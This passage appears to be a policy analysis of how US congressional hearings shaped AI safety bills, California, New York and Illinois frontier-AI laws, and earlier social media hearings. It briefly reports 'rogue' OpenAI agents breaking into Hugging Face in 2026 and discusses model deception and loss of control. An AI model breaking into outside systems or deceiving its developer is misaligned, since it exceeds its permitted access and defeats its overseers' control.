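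xAI had only a draft framework by the February 2025 deadline, which set specific limits on dangerous capabilities. In July it released Grok 4 without the usual model report, although it had committed to sharing test results. Grok 4 exceeded the draft's limits on hacking ability, according to Stelling and colleagues. xAI published its final framework in August without those limits and did not publicly explain the changes.

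xAI did so again in June 2026, when it removed a rule that a model must give dishonest answers less than half the time on a test called MASK. That was a very lenient limit, but outsiders could at least check it.

### What Congress has done with this

Schatz asked OpenAI about some of the same promises in 2025, and House Democrats did so in August 2026. It is less clear whether any member of Congress has confronted a company with an auditor's findings.

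The audits would help a committee by showing where public evidence is lacking. A senator could use questions for the record to ask a company what it has done about each indicator on which it scored zero. The committee could also subpoena the company's internal documents. It could keep sensitive security details out of the public record and still report whether the company had kept its promises.

Wang and colleagues do not count testimony as sharing information with the government, because the company does not initiate it and it is not an ongoing arrangement. That is a sensible reading of the commitment, but it means a company's frank answers to a committee would not improve its score on that indicator.

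### Do companies keep the promises they make to Congress?

None of these audits compares promises made under congressional questioning with other promises. There could be a difference in either direction. An executive who makes a promise to a senator knows that the senator may bring it up at the next hearing, and the transcript makes the promise hard to deny. But an executive under pressure may choose words that commit the company to very little, or promise something it has nearly finished.

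The episodes since 2023 are too few and too mixed to show whether companies keep their safety promises. After the senators' 2024 letter, OpenAI quickly gave the government the early access it had said it was working on, but nobody outside the company can check whether it is honoring its pledge to devote 20 percent of its computing to safety.

A proper comparison would start with a list of every specific promise the main developers have made since May 2023, whether in testimony, letters to Congress, blog posts or agreements with governments. Researchers would pair each promise made under questioning with another that the same company made at about the same time, on a similar subject, and with about the same precision and difficulty. Otherwise, a company could look more honest before Congress simply by making easier promises there.

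A year after each promise fell due, reviewers who did not know where it came from would judge whether the company had kept it, partly kept it or broken it. They would need a separate category for promises that nobody outside the company can check. If promises to Congress ended up in that category more often than other promises, that would itself be an important finding.

The main obstacle is the small number of cases. Suppose companies keep 60 percent of their ordinary promises and 75 percent of those they make under questioning. Researchers would need roughly 150 promises of each kind to have a good chance of detecting that difference. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have rarely testified, so there may not yet be enough promises to Congress, even including every letter and written answer.

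## What Congress and the states made into law

As of early December 2026, no federal statute requires frontier developers to address catastrophic risk. Members of Congress, including the senators who ran the hearings, have made many proposals, but none has become law. California's law on the subject took effect in January 2026, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on January 1, 2027. California can now fine a large developer that ignores its own safety framework.

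The federal government briefly had a binding rule. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to make developers report their largest training runs and safety test results. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. His administration's export controls on two Anthropic models in June 2026 showed that officials can sometimes stop a release under older laws. But those laws contain no safety standards for AI, and each administration can decide whether to use them.

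### From a licensing plan to a testing bill

The proposal most shaped by the hearings is a short framework that Blumenthal and Hawley published in September 2023, after the first two hearings in their "Oversight of AI" series. Under the framework, an independent body would license companies that develop advanced general-purpose models and could audit them. People harmed by AI could sue, and developers would have to disclose their models' limits. The senators gave GPT-4 as an example of a model that would need a license, whereas Altman's plan would apparently have exempted it.

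The framework largely meets the tests for whether the hearings caused it. It came after them, it included the licensing and audits that several witnesses had requested, and the two senators who had led the questioning wrote it. The part about lawsuits is the exception, because Hawley was already arguing for them at the first hearing. But the framework remained an outline, and the two senators never turned its licensing body into a bill that the Senate could vote on.

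Their next bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which they introduced in September 2025, was narrower. It would set up a testing program in the Energy Department for models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, a level that only the largest training runs reach. Developers would have to take part before releasing such a model or pay at least $1 million for each day of the violation. The program would test for risks including loss of control, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

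After the agent breaches of 2026, the two senators asked congressional leaders for a vote on their bill. They wrote in their letter that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*), and cited the rogue agents as proof of the danger. The bill was almost a year old by then, so the breaches explain why they pressed for a vote, but not the bill's contents. Hawley told reporters that the administration was already doing some of this testing informally, and that he wanted to "put a little more process around it".

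### Schumer's forums and the 2024 roadmap

Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, thought ordinary hearings were too slow for AI. Between September and December 2023, he hosted nine closed "AI Insight Forums". Altman, Zuckerberg, Musk, Pichai and Nadella attended the first, on September 13, along with labor and civil rights leaders. Schumer asked the guests whether the government should have a role in regulating AI, and told reporters afterwards that they had all raised their hands.

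That show of hands committed nobody to any particular rule. Hawley objected to inviting the biggest companies to advise Congress in private. A closed forum may produce franker conversation than a hearing, but it leaves no full public transcript to quote to the companies later.

Schumer and three colleagues, Democrat Martin Heinrich and Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young, published their conclusions in May 2024 as *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*. Their most concrete recommendation was to raise federal spending on AI research outside defense to at least $32 billion a year. On safety, they mostly asked the regular committees to consider possible rules. No law on frontier models came out of those committees before Republicans took over the Senate in January 2025.

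In 2024 the Senate Commerce Committee approved a bill on AI innovation and accountability by John Thune, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. The full Senate never passed it, but Thune became majority leader after the majority changed, and he and Klobuchar used the bill as the starting point for their negotiations in 2026.

### The vote to leave state laws alone

Congress's most important vote on AI regulation concerned state laws. In May 2025 the House passed a large tax and spending bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Two weeks earlier, Altman had told the Senate Commerce Committee he found it hard to imagine complying with 50 different sets of rules. His testimony helped the supporters' case, but the industry had been making the same argument for months.

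Ted Cruz, the committee's chairman, rewrote the ban for the Senate as a condition of receiving federal money. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, negotiated a shorter ban with him, then withdrew her support. She argued that Congress should not block state protections before passing its own laws on children's safety and privacy. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, with only Thom Tillis, a Republican, voting to keep it.

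The margin exaggerates how much senators opposed preemption, since even Cruz voted to remove the ban once it was clear he would lose. Still, the vote had a large practical effect because it left state legislatures free to keep regulating AI, and California enacted its frontier AI law three months later.

In December 2025, Trump tried to achieve some of the same result without Congress by ordering the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. But an executive order can't repeal a state law, so companies still wanted Congress to act.

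### Why the Senate talks of September 2026 stalled

*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 10 that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill within a week. Thune, Klobuchar and Cruz were negotiating it. The details came mainly from unnamed aides and a lobbyist because the senators had published no text.

The draft included a duty of care requiring developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic harm. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), the negotiators considered letting the commerce secretary demand proof that a company was taking reasonable steps. Stan (2026) explained in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the government could also block the release of certain unsafe models, and a company could challenge that decision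 in federal court. In return, the bill would override state AI laws.

Under a duty of care, a company could choose its own methods but would have to show that they were reasonable. Compliance would be harder to check than with a fixed rule, such as a requirement for thirty days of outside testing, but the standard would be easier to keep up to date as AI changes. It also depends heavily on who judges what is reasonable, and the senators could not agree on who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that companies work with government experts to test and verify their models. Cruz later said he wanted a role for "independent judges".

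*AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI was the company most supportive of the talks. Anthropic, many Democrats and AI safety groups worried that the result would let the industry police itself. On September 16, a coalition that included Consumer Reports and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund asked Senate leaders for binding standards set by the government and mandatory independent audits. In its letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), the coalition also asked Congress not to "eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards".

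Congress had also nearly run out of time to act before the November elections, according to *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Cruz had already canceled a markup, a session at which a committee amends and votes on bills, before the August recess, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety. On September 29, he and Klobuchar acknowledged that the talks were at a standstill. "I'm frustrated by that," Cruz said, as quoted in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

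Hawley held the "Rogue AI" hearing the next day, so it came too late to help the negotiators before the election, and its testimony cannot have prompted the talks. The breaches and the public warnings from AI companies' employees better explain the sudden interest.

Cruz also blocked a bill to create an AI Safety Board. Any one senator can block a bill that its supporters try to pass by unanimous consent, a shortcut that avoids a lengthy floor debate.

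### The FRONTIER Act changes sides

In the House, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. Work on the bill began before the disclosure. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) traces it to the broader Great American AI Act, which the two members had released in draft in June.

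The July version set different requirements for developers of different sizes. These requirements included published plans for managing risk, independent audits and reports of serious incidents, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The July version lost support among Democrats and safety groups because it also would have displaced state laws on AI development for three years.

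Trahan revised the bill in November. In the new version, independent organizations would test advanced models under the oversight of a regulator in the Commerce Department, and the government could block dangerous models. Stronger state laws would remain in force. The bill would still not set binding federal safety standards.

The revision won over some critics of preemption, but Trahan may have lost her Republican partner over it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that Obernolte was still talking to her but had not formally signed on to the new version. Preemption was the main thing Republicans and the industry could gain from a federal law, so removing it gave them less reason to accept the audits.

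### Bills that would let the government stop a model

Two other proposals from late 2026 go further than the FRONTIER Act. Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican from Utah, released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19 and a discussion draft about two weeks later. Under the draft, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the commerce secretary could stop a release.

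The draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the AI Safety Institute, limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require "meaningful human oversight" of their development. Hashim and colleagues think the center could use this power to forbid fully automated AI research. Most of the bill's duties would begin 18 months after it became law, so if the president signed it in March 2027, they would begin in September 2028. The commerce secretary's emergency power to halt a model would start almost immediately.

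Several provisions address points that witnesses raised at the "Rogue AI" hearing, including evaluations during development and human supervision of AI research. The draft would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against outsiders, much as Ohm suggested.

The timing and content of the bill are consistent with the hearing having influenced it, but there are other obvious possible causes. Many experts had suggested the same measures elsewhere, and the bill's sponsors sit in the House, not on Hawley's subcommittee. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) cites recent incidents and warnings from experts but does not mention the hearing. The hearing may have supplied some of the bill's details, but the breaches alone would probably have prompted a similar bill.

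Around the same time, Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act, which would require companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. Altman had proposed a similar requirement in May 2023 but opposed it by 2025. Schiff gave his reasons for the bill in September in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026). He wrote that he had spent four years learning about AI from experts, companies and researchers, and that Congress had "failed on social media", but he didn't credit any particular hearing.

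Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published six principles on October 7. Under the most important one for frontier developers, NIST would set enforceable safety standards, and no covered model could go on the market until an independent audit confirmed that it met them (Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026)). Earlier in the year she had cosponsored a bill under which NIST would write only voluntary testing standards. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) connects her shift to the recent rise in safety concerns. She has not yet written a bill or chosen the penalties.

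Some members want a simpler remedy. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, would require a kill switch in powerful models and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns. Senator John Kennedy, who had asked Altman for plain-English reforms in 2023, planned his own kill switch bill. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed the most restrictive measure, a ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a vote on the Kennedy, Sanders or Hawley proposals.

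| Proposal | Originating hearing | Main duty or power | Furthest stage by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework, 2023 | "Oversight of AI", May and July 2023 | License for advanced models | Outline |
| Thune–Klobuchar accountability bill, 2023–24 | None known | Transparency and risk assessment | Committee approval |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act, 2025 | Grew out of the same senators' work | Federal testing before release | Introduced; sponsors sought a vote |
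| Senate Commerce draft, 2026 | None known | Duty of care; power to block models | Unpublished; talks stalled |
| AI Safety Board bill | None known | New federal board | Cruz blocked it |
| Lieu–Moran bill, 2026 | None known | Kill switch | No floor vote |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | None known | Risk plans, audits, incident reports | Introduced |
| FRONTIER Act, November 2026 | None known | Evaluations; power to block models | Revised bill |
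| Cantwell principles, 2026 | None known | Federal standards; audit before release | Outline |
| SAFE AI Act, 2026 | Possibly "Rogue AI" | Federal standards and evaluators | Discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act, 2026 | None known | Approval before release | Introduced |
| Sanders–Casar bill, 2026 | None known | Ban on superintelligence | No floor vote |

Of these bills, only the Thune–Klobuchar bill got through a committee, in the previous Congress. By contrast, the GUARD Act on chatbots and children, which followed a hearing with bereaved parents, won unanimous committee approval in 2026. Members agree more easily on protecting children from a familiar product than on regulating a risk that some of them, including the Speaker, think the industry exaggerates.

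### California makes companies follow their own frameworks

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, covers any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 calculations. It puts heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million, which it calls "large" developers. A startup that trained such a model and had annual revenue of $200 million would have to report serious incidents and publish basic information about the model, but would not have to publish a safety framework.

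Large developers must do more:

- They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and follow it.
- If they make a material change to the framework, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days.
- They must regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

Under the law, a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The risk must come from specific causes, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. The law also protects employees who report such risks.

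The duty to follow the framework makes a voluntary commitment legally binding. Before 2026, a developer that broke its own safety rules mainly risked bad publicity. Now the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The rule on changes also addresses the unannounced revisions that auditors found. But a company can still weaken its framework if it publishes the change and gives a reason. The rule would allow Anthropic's decision to narrow its promise to pause, since the company announced and explained it.

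The fines are small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of revenue for a company that just meets the $500 million threshold, and 0.002 percent for one with revenue of $50 billion. Under the Blumenthal–Hawley testing bill, a violation lasting 100 days would cost at least $100 million.

The 2026 breaches exposed a gap in the reporting duty. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. But a loss of control counts as such an incident only if it injures or kills someone. A model's deception of its developer counts only if it happens outside a test designed to produce deception and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without physically hurting anyone, so OpenAI could argue that it owed the state no report.

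How much the law achieves will depend partly on how California's officials interpret provisions like these. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), argues that the officials' choices will affect AI policy well outside the state.

### New York and Illinois add deadlines and audits

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three state laws together because they all rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York's RAISE Act applies to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and a first violation can cost up to $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Later violations can cost up to $3 million. California gives developers longer to report, up to 15 days after they identify an incident.

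Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The law goes beyond the September 2026 accord, whose promise of outside audits is voluntary.

None of the three laws requires a license or a government test before release. A company that publishes its framework, follows it and reports incidents on time can therefore release a model that outsiders consider dangerous. In that respect, the state laws are milder than what Altman, Amodei, Bengio and Russell asked of Congress in 2023.

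### What the states owed to Congress

California's legislators drew more on the companies' own practices than on congressional testimony. In the findings at the start of SB 53, they noted that major developers had voluntarily published safety frameworks, but that some did not report enough to protect the public. They also relied on a report by experts Governor Gavin Newsom convened after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047, in September 2024.

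Congress may have had some influence through the people who testified. In July 2023, Bengio and Russell asked senators to require licensing, and the following summer they publicly supported SB 1047. But they held these views before the Senate invited them, and they could have advised California without testifying to the Senate.

Eight House Democrats from California, however, urged Newsom to veto SB 1047 if it passed. OpenAI also opposed the bill. In August 2024 OpenAI's Jason Kwon, who had answered the senators' questions about whistleblowers three weeks earlier, wrote that the federal government should handle such rules. OpenAI could thus argue against a state law by pointing to a possible federal one, even though no federal bill was close to passing.

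Federal inaction is the clearest influence on the state laws, and both governors acknowledged it. When Newsom signed SB 53, his office said the law filled a gap left by the federal government's failure to pass a comprehensive AI policy. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York described the RAISE Act as building on California's law while Washington lagged behind. The order of events supports these statements, although they are a little self-serving, since governors like to contrast themselves with Congress. If Congress had enacted a federal standard in 2024 that preempted state law, it would have left little room for either act.

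The states have since influenced Congress. The July version of the FRONTIER Act required published frameworks and incident reports, as California already did. A draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated in October 2026 would apply only when at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage were at stake, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*. Those figures are almost identical to SB 53's.

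### Preemption, China, committees and lobbying

Preemption has been the hardest issue to settle because each side has a reasonable fear. Companies sell the same model everywhere, so the strictest state can end up setting the rules for the whole country, and three different reporting deadlines create extra work without obviously making anyone safer. Supporters of state laws fear that Congress would replace existing protections with a weaker standard that it might then neglect for years.

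One possible compromise is a federal floor, which would set minimum rules and let states go further. Jacobs describes the SAFE AI Act as "a floor – not a ceiling". The MONITOR Act and the revised FRONTIER Act would also leave stronger state laws in place. But a floor gives companies less of what they want, since they would still have to keep up with 50 state legislatures. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that in late November the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, was still arguing for a single national rulebook.

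The argument about China is stronger against a moratorium than against reporting or audit rules. Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that a moratorium on AI development would cost the United States its "edge to China", and he might be right about a long one. But a developer can report an incident within 72 hours, or let an auditor inspect its controls, without stopping its research. Trump objected more broadly, writing that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He also called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax.

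Committee boundaries have kept the senators who know most about the hearings away from the main negotiations. Hawley and Blumenthal questioned AI companies and their critics in Judiciary and Homeland Security subcommittees. The Commerce Committee oversees NIST and the federal AI testing center, so Cruz had a central role in the bill. Even Cantwell, his committee's senior Democrat, was not part of the talks. Her absence made it easier for three senators to agree on a draft, but it might lose them Democratic votes later.

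Lobbying makes all of this harder, partly because the companies disagree. OpenAI supported the Commerce talks that Anthropic distrusted. Anthropic then circulated its own bill. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) considered the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might even make dangerous releases legally harder to stop than they are now. Anthropic had an interest in that question because the administration had forced two of its models off the market in June. Hashim writes as a critic, but his objection deserves attention because Anthropic has long presented itself as the company that wants stronger safety rules.

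Most bills fail in every Congress, and Trump and Johnson had publicly opposed new restrictions, so the lack of a federal law does not prove that lobbyists defeated one. The lobbying probably had more effect on the details, such as who would run the tests and whether state laws would remain in force.

### What changes in January 2027

Every pending bill in the table will expire when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Sponsors can reintroduce the same text, but they will have to start from the beginning. Cruz said in September that a markup was still possible in the "lame duck" session between the election and January 3.

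Democrats will then take control of Congress, and Hashim and colleagues expect many more hearings and subpoenas. Cantwell could again chair the Commerce Committee and decide which AI bill gets a markup. Casar and his colleagues would no longer need Johnson's agreement to question chief executives under oath. Lieu has privately proposed a bipartisan House committee devoted to AI. Blumenthal is the senior Democrat on the Senate's investigations subcommittee. If he becomes its chair, he could subpoena, without Republican consent, the OpenAI documents that Hawley requested by letter.

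Passing a law will remain much harder than demanding documents. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats will still need Republicans such as Hawley. Trump can also veto anything that passes, and overriding him takes two-thirds of both chambers. He did sign an accord that left open turning its promises into law over time, which gives negotiators a place to start. Republicans are likely to ask for preemption in return, which could displace California's law and the New York and Illinois laws that will have just taken effect.

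## How hearings on privacy and social media turned out

Congress questioned social media companies for years before it turned to AI, so there has been more time to see how those disputes developed. Four sets of hearings are the most useful for comparison: those with Mark Zuckerberg about Facebook in April 2018, the whistleblower Frances Haugen in October 2021, TikTok's chief executive in March 2023, and five social media executives in January 2024. All four drew heavy press coverage, so they probably achieved more than an ordinary hearing does.

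### Facebook and Cambridge Analytica

In 2013 a Cambridge University researcher made a personality quiz that about 300,000 Facebook users installed. Facebook's rules also let the quiz collect data about those users' friends, and the researcher passed data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. In March 2018 news organizations reported that the firm might never have deleted the data. Facebook later estimated that the firm might have had data on up to 87 million people.

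Two Senate committees questioned Zuckerberg together on April 10, and a House committee questioned him the next day. Members asked whether Facebook would get users' permission before sharing their data, tell them quickly about breaches and accept regulation. On the day of the Senate hearing, Senators Ed Markey and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to require opt-in consent. Nextgov's *Will government regulate Facebook?* (2018) reported that it was unclear whether any new rules would follow.

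Facebook arrived with a list of changes. According to Zuckerberg (2018), in *Testimony of Mark Zuckerberg*, the company would:

- cut off an app's access to a person's data after three months without use;
- give apps only a user's name, photo and email address, unless Facebook approved more;
- investigate every app that had access to large amounts of data before 2014;
- make buyers of political ads confirm their identity and location, and show who had paid;
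- have more than 20,000 people working on security and content review by the end of the year, up from about 15,000.

Facebook wrote this list before any member questioned Zuckerberg. It had announced the limits on apps on March 21, after members of Congress had called for him to testify but before the committees had set a date. Facebook had already made the most important fix in 2014, when it stopped apps from collecting the data of users' friends in the way the quiz's maker had.

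Facebook kept several of these promises. It opened a public archive of political ads in May 2018, and by September 2019 it had suspended tens of thousands of apps. Zuckerberg also endorsed the Honest Ads Act, which would have turned similar ad rules into law, but Congress never passed it.

The hearings also produced a large written record. Facebook said the House and Senate committees had sent it over 2,000 questions, compared with the 23 that House Democrats sent OpenAI in August 2026.

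Two other possible causes of Facebook's privacy changes are at least as strong as the hearings. Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect on May 25, 2018, with fines of up to 4 percent of a company's worldwide revenue. Digital Trends reported that Zuckerberg told senators Facebook was making changes to comply with it. The Federal Trade Commission was also investigating whether Facebook had broken an earlier privacy agreement.

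In July 2019 the FTC announced that Facebook would pay $5 billion for violating a 2012 order by deceiving users about their control over their data. The penalty was about 9 percent of Facebook's 2018 revenue and nearly 20 times the largest previous penalty for privacy or data security, according to Hunton's *FTC announces record-breaking Facebook settlement order* (2019). Facebook also had to create an independent privacy committee on its board, which no hearing had achieved. The FTC could impose these terms because Facebook had agreed to the enforceable 2012 order years before the scandal.

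### How the hearings may have helped California

The best evidence that Zuckerberg's testimony affected a law comes from California. A campaign there was collecting support for a ballot measure that would let people find out what data companies held about them and who received it. Facebook had given $200,000 to the opposing campaign in February 2018. On April 11, as the hearings ended, the company said it would give no more.

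According to WSHU's *Facebook Will Stop Funding Opposition To A User Privacy Initiative In California* (2018), Mary Ross, who led the campaign for the measure, attributed the decision to public outcry and the pressure during Zuckerberg's testimony. She had no inside knowledge of the decision, and it is unclear from her answer how much the hearings added to the outcry. But the decision came around the time of the testimony, and it would have been awkward for Zuckerberg to apologize to Congress while his company paid to defeat a privacy measure.

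Facebook conceded little. It still called the measure flawed, and Google, Verizon and Comcast, which had each contributed the same amount, continued to oppose it. The measure's backers then withdrew it in exchange for the California Consumer Privacy Act, which the legislature passed on June 28, 79 days after the Senate hearing. The hearing might have strengthened the backers' position in that negotiation, but the legislature probably moved so fast mainly because of the threat of a popular vote.

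In September, executives from AT&T, Amazon, Apple, Charter, Google and Twitter testified to the Senate Commerce Committee, and all six supported a federal privacy law that would preempt California's, according to EFF's *Consumer privacy hearing no one representing consumers* (2018). The committee invited no consumer group to the hearing. Its chairman, John Thune, acknowledged the "angst" this had caused and promised more varied panels.

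AdExchanger's *Senate Committee Holds Hearing To Discuss Federal Data Privacy Legislation* linked the demand for federal rules to California's law, because companies wanted to avoid different rules in every state. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Congress, Set a Strong Privacy Baseline for US Citizens* quoted one of the group's officials as saying that industry was "pleading with Congress to write a federal privacy law". Five years later, Senator Dick Durbin told Altman he could not recall large corporations pleading for regulation, but they had done so in 2018, for a law that would also have freed them from California's stricter one.

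### What executives meant by privacy

In a 2021 book that Leach quotes, law professor Ari Waldman found that technology executives presented privacy as a matter of control "every time" they testified to the Senate Commerce Committee from 2015 to 2020. He counted more than fifteen such hearings.

On this view, people have privacy if they can choose what to disclose, to whom and when. A company can then satisfy its users with settings and consent forms, and continue to collect as much data as they allow. Waldman thinks this idea is so narrow that companies can honestly claim to care about privacy while doing little to protect it. In his 2018 testimony, for example, Zuckerberg promised under the heading "Building better controls" to show people which apps they had connected to Facebook and make it easier to disconnect them. But the quiz had also collected data about its users' friends, who had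 never used it themselves and so wouldn't have found it on such a list.

A different approach limits what a company may collect. A flashlight app, for example, does not need the user's contacts, so a strict limit would bar the company from collecting them. Under the control approach, the company could ask for them, and many people would tap "agree".

Waldman's finding covers five years and many different witnesses, so it is good evidence that the industry's message was consistent, but weaker evidence that the message persuaded Congress. The two federal privacy bills that got furthest, in 2022 and 2024, both limited data collection to what a product or service needs, except for a list of permitted uses. Kerry (2026) writes in *Springtime in Washington means it's time for another round of federal privacy* that consent forms had by then drawn widespread criticism, including from influential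 legislators.

But neither bill passed, and the industry's preferred approach has done better in the states. According to Kerry, most state privacy laws let companies collect whatever data their own privacy policies disclose. State legislators don't attend Senate hearings, so the companies must have reached them in other ways, such as lobbying.

### Two failed privacy bills and a third attempt

After 2018, nobody in Congress could plausibly claim that privacy needed more study. In 2019, after what he calls numerous hearings, Kerry, a Brookings fellow who has long worked on privacy, classed two disputes as "endgame issues", meaning that ready-made solutions existed but the parties disagreed sharply. The disputes were whether a federal law should override state laws and whether individuals could sue, and more testimony was unlikely to settle either.

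Those two issues helped defeat both bills. The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the American Data Privacy and Protection Act of 2022 by 53 votes to 2, but Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, declined to hold a floor vote because California's leaders objected to the partial override of their state's law. Its successor, the American Privacy Rights Act of 2024, never reached a full committee vote. Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Republican who chaired the committee, dropped its civil rights section to satisfy members of her party, and so lost the support of Democrats and many outside groups. Senator Ted Cruz opposed letting individuals sue, and Republican leaders in the House did not want the bill.

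Senators largely dropped the subject after that. IAPP's *US Senate subcommittee explores core principles for federal privacy framework* reported that the July 30, 2025 hearing was their first in more than a year solely on a federal privacy law.

In April 2026 House Republicans released the SECURE Data Act, which would override state privacy laws and leave enforcement to the FTC and state attorneys general. A House subcommittee split along party lines over the bill in June, according to StateScoop's *SECURE Data Act*. ITIF's *Comparing recent federal data privacy bills* (2026) favors the bill but said in July that any federal privacy bill would "face an uphill battle toward becoming law". The SECURE Data Act does not appear to have passed the House by early December.

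States have filled the gap, with 21 comprehensive privacy laws by April 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *SECURE Data Act* (2026). Kerry points out that each new law makes a federal override harder, because more state officials have a law to defend. Supporters of a national AI law have reason to worry, since three states already have frontier AI laws.

### Frances Haugen and Instagram

In September 2021, The Wall Street Journal began publishing internal Facebook documents that Haugen, a former product manager, had copied. According to one internal slide, Instagram made body image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. Facebook replied that the figure covered only girls who already had such problems.

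Haugen testified to a Senate Commerce subcommittee on October 5. She asked for a federal body with the expertise to oversee social media, access to company data for outside researchers, and legal liability for how platforms rank posts. She also favored showing posts in chronological order, so that an algorithm would not choose the most provocative ones. Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, wanted Zuckerberg to testify, and several members of Congress wanted the company to abandon Instagram Kids, a planned version for children under 13.

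Facebook paused Instagram Kids on September 27, three days before its head of safety testified to the same subcommittee and eight days before Haugen did. The company also had other reasons to pause the project. Members of Congress had been writing to it about the plan since the spring, 44 attorneys general had asked it in May to drop the plan, and the newspaper had published the leaked research on teenage girls two weeks before the pause. The leak is the most likely cause, and the upcoming hearing probably affected the date.

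Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, testified in Zuckerberg's place on December 8. The day before, Instagram launched a reminder to take breaks and promised tools for parents. Mosseri also told the senators that Instagram was working on a chronological feed. The parental tools and the feed arrived the following March, although users could not make the feed their default. Mosseri had promised features that were already in development, as OpenAI would do in 2024 when it told senators about early access for government testers.

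Britain's children's code may have contributed to the wider changes to teenagers' accounts. The code, which requires online services to consider young users' interests in their design, came fully into force in September 2021. Instagram began making new accounts private by default for users under 16 that July, before the leak.

None of Haugen's main requests became federal law, but her documents contributed to a joint investigation of Instagram that state attorneys general announced in November 2021. Two years later, 41 states and the District of Columbia sued Meta, Facebook's parent company. The lawsuits have an advantage over a hearing because they can force Meta to hand over documents and pay damages. California also passed a law in 2022 modeled on the British code, but courts have blocked much of it.

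### TikTok gets its own law

Shou Zi Chew, TikTok's chief executive, testified to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on March 23, 2023. Members of both parties feared that the Chinese government could get Americans' data from ByteDance, the app's Chinese owner, or influence what Americans saw. McMorris Rodgers told Chew that the app should be banned. Other members questioned him about dangers to young users, including drugs and self-harm.

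TikTok had been working since 2022 on Project Texas, a plan to store Americans' data with the US company Oracle under the control of a separate American unit. Chew presented it to the committee as the solution, but few members seemed to believe him. Their doubts had some basis, because ByteDance had admitted in December 2022 that employees had improperly obtained American journalists' data.

Thirteen months after the hearing, President Biden signed a law that required ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or see the app banned. The House committee that questioned Chew had approved the bill 50 to 0. No other hearing on social media has led to a federal law that so closely matched what members demanded of the company.

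Still, the hearing was only one cause of the law. Trump had tried to ban TikTok in 2020, and Congress banned it from federal devices in December 2022, before Chew appeared. Intelligence officials briefed members privately, including just before the committee's vote in March 2024. TikTok then annoyed many of them by urging its users to call Congress. Lawmakers attached the final bill to a foreign aid package, which made it harder to vote against. Chew's testimony probably convinced some members that the company's own plan wasn't enough, but it didn't make a law inevitable, since an earlier bill from the month of the hearing had stalled.

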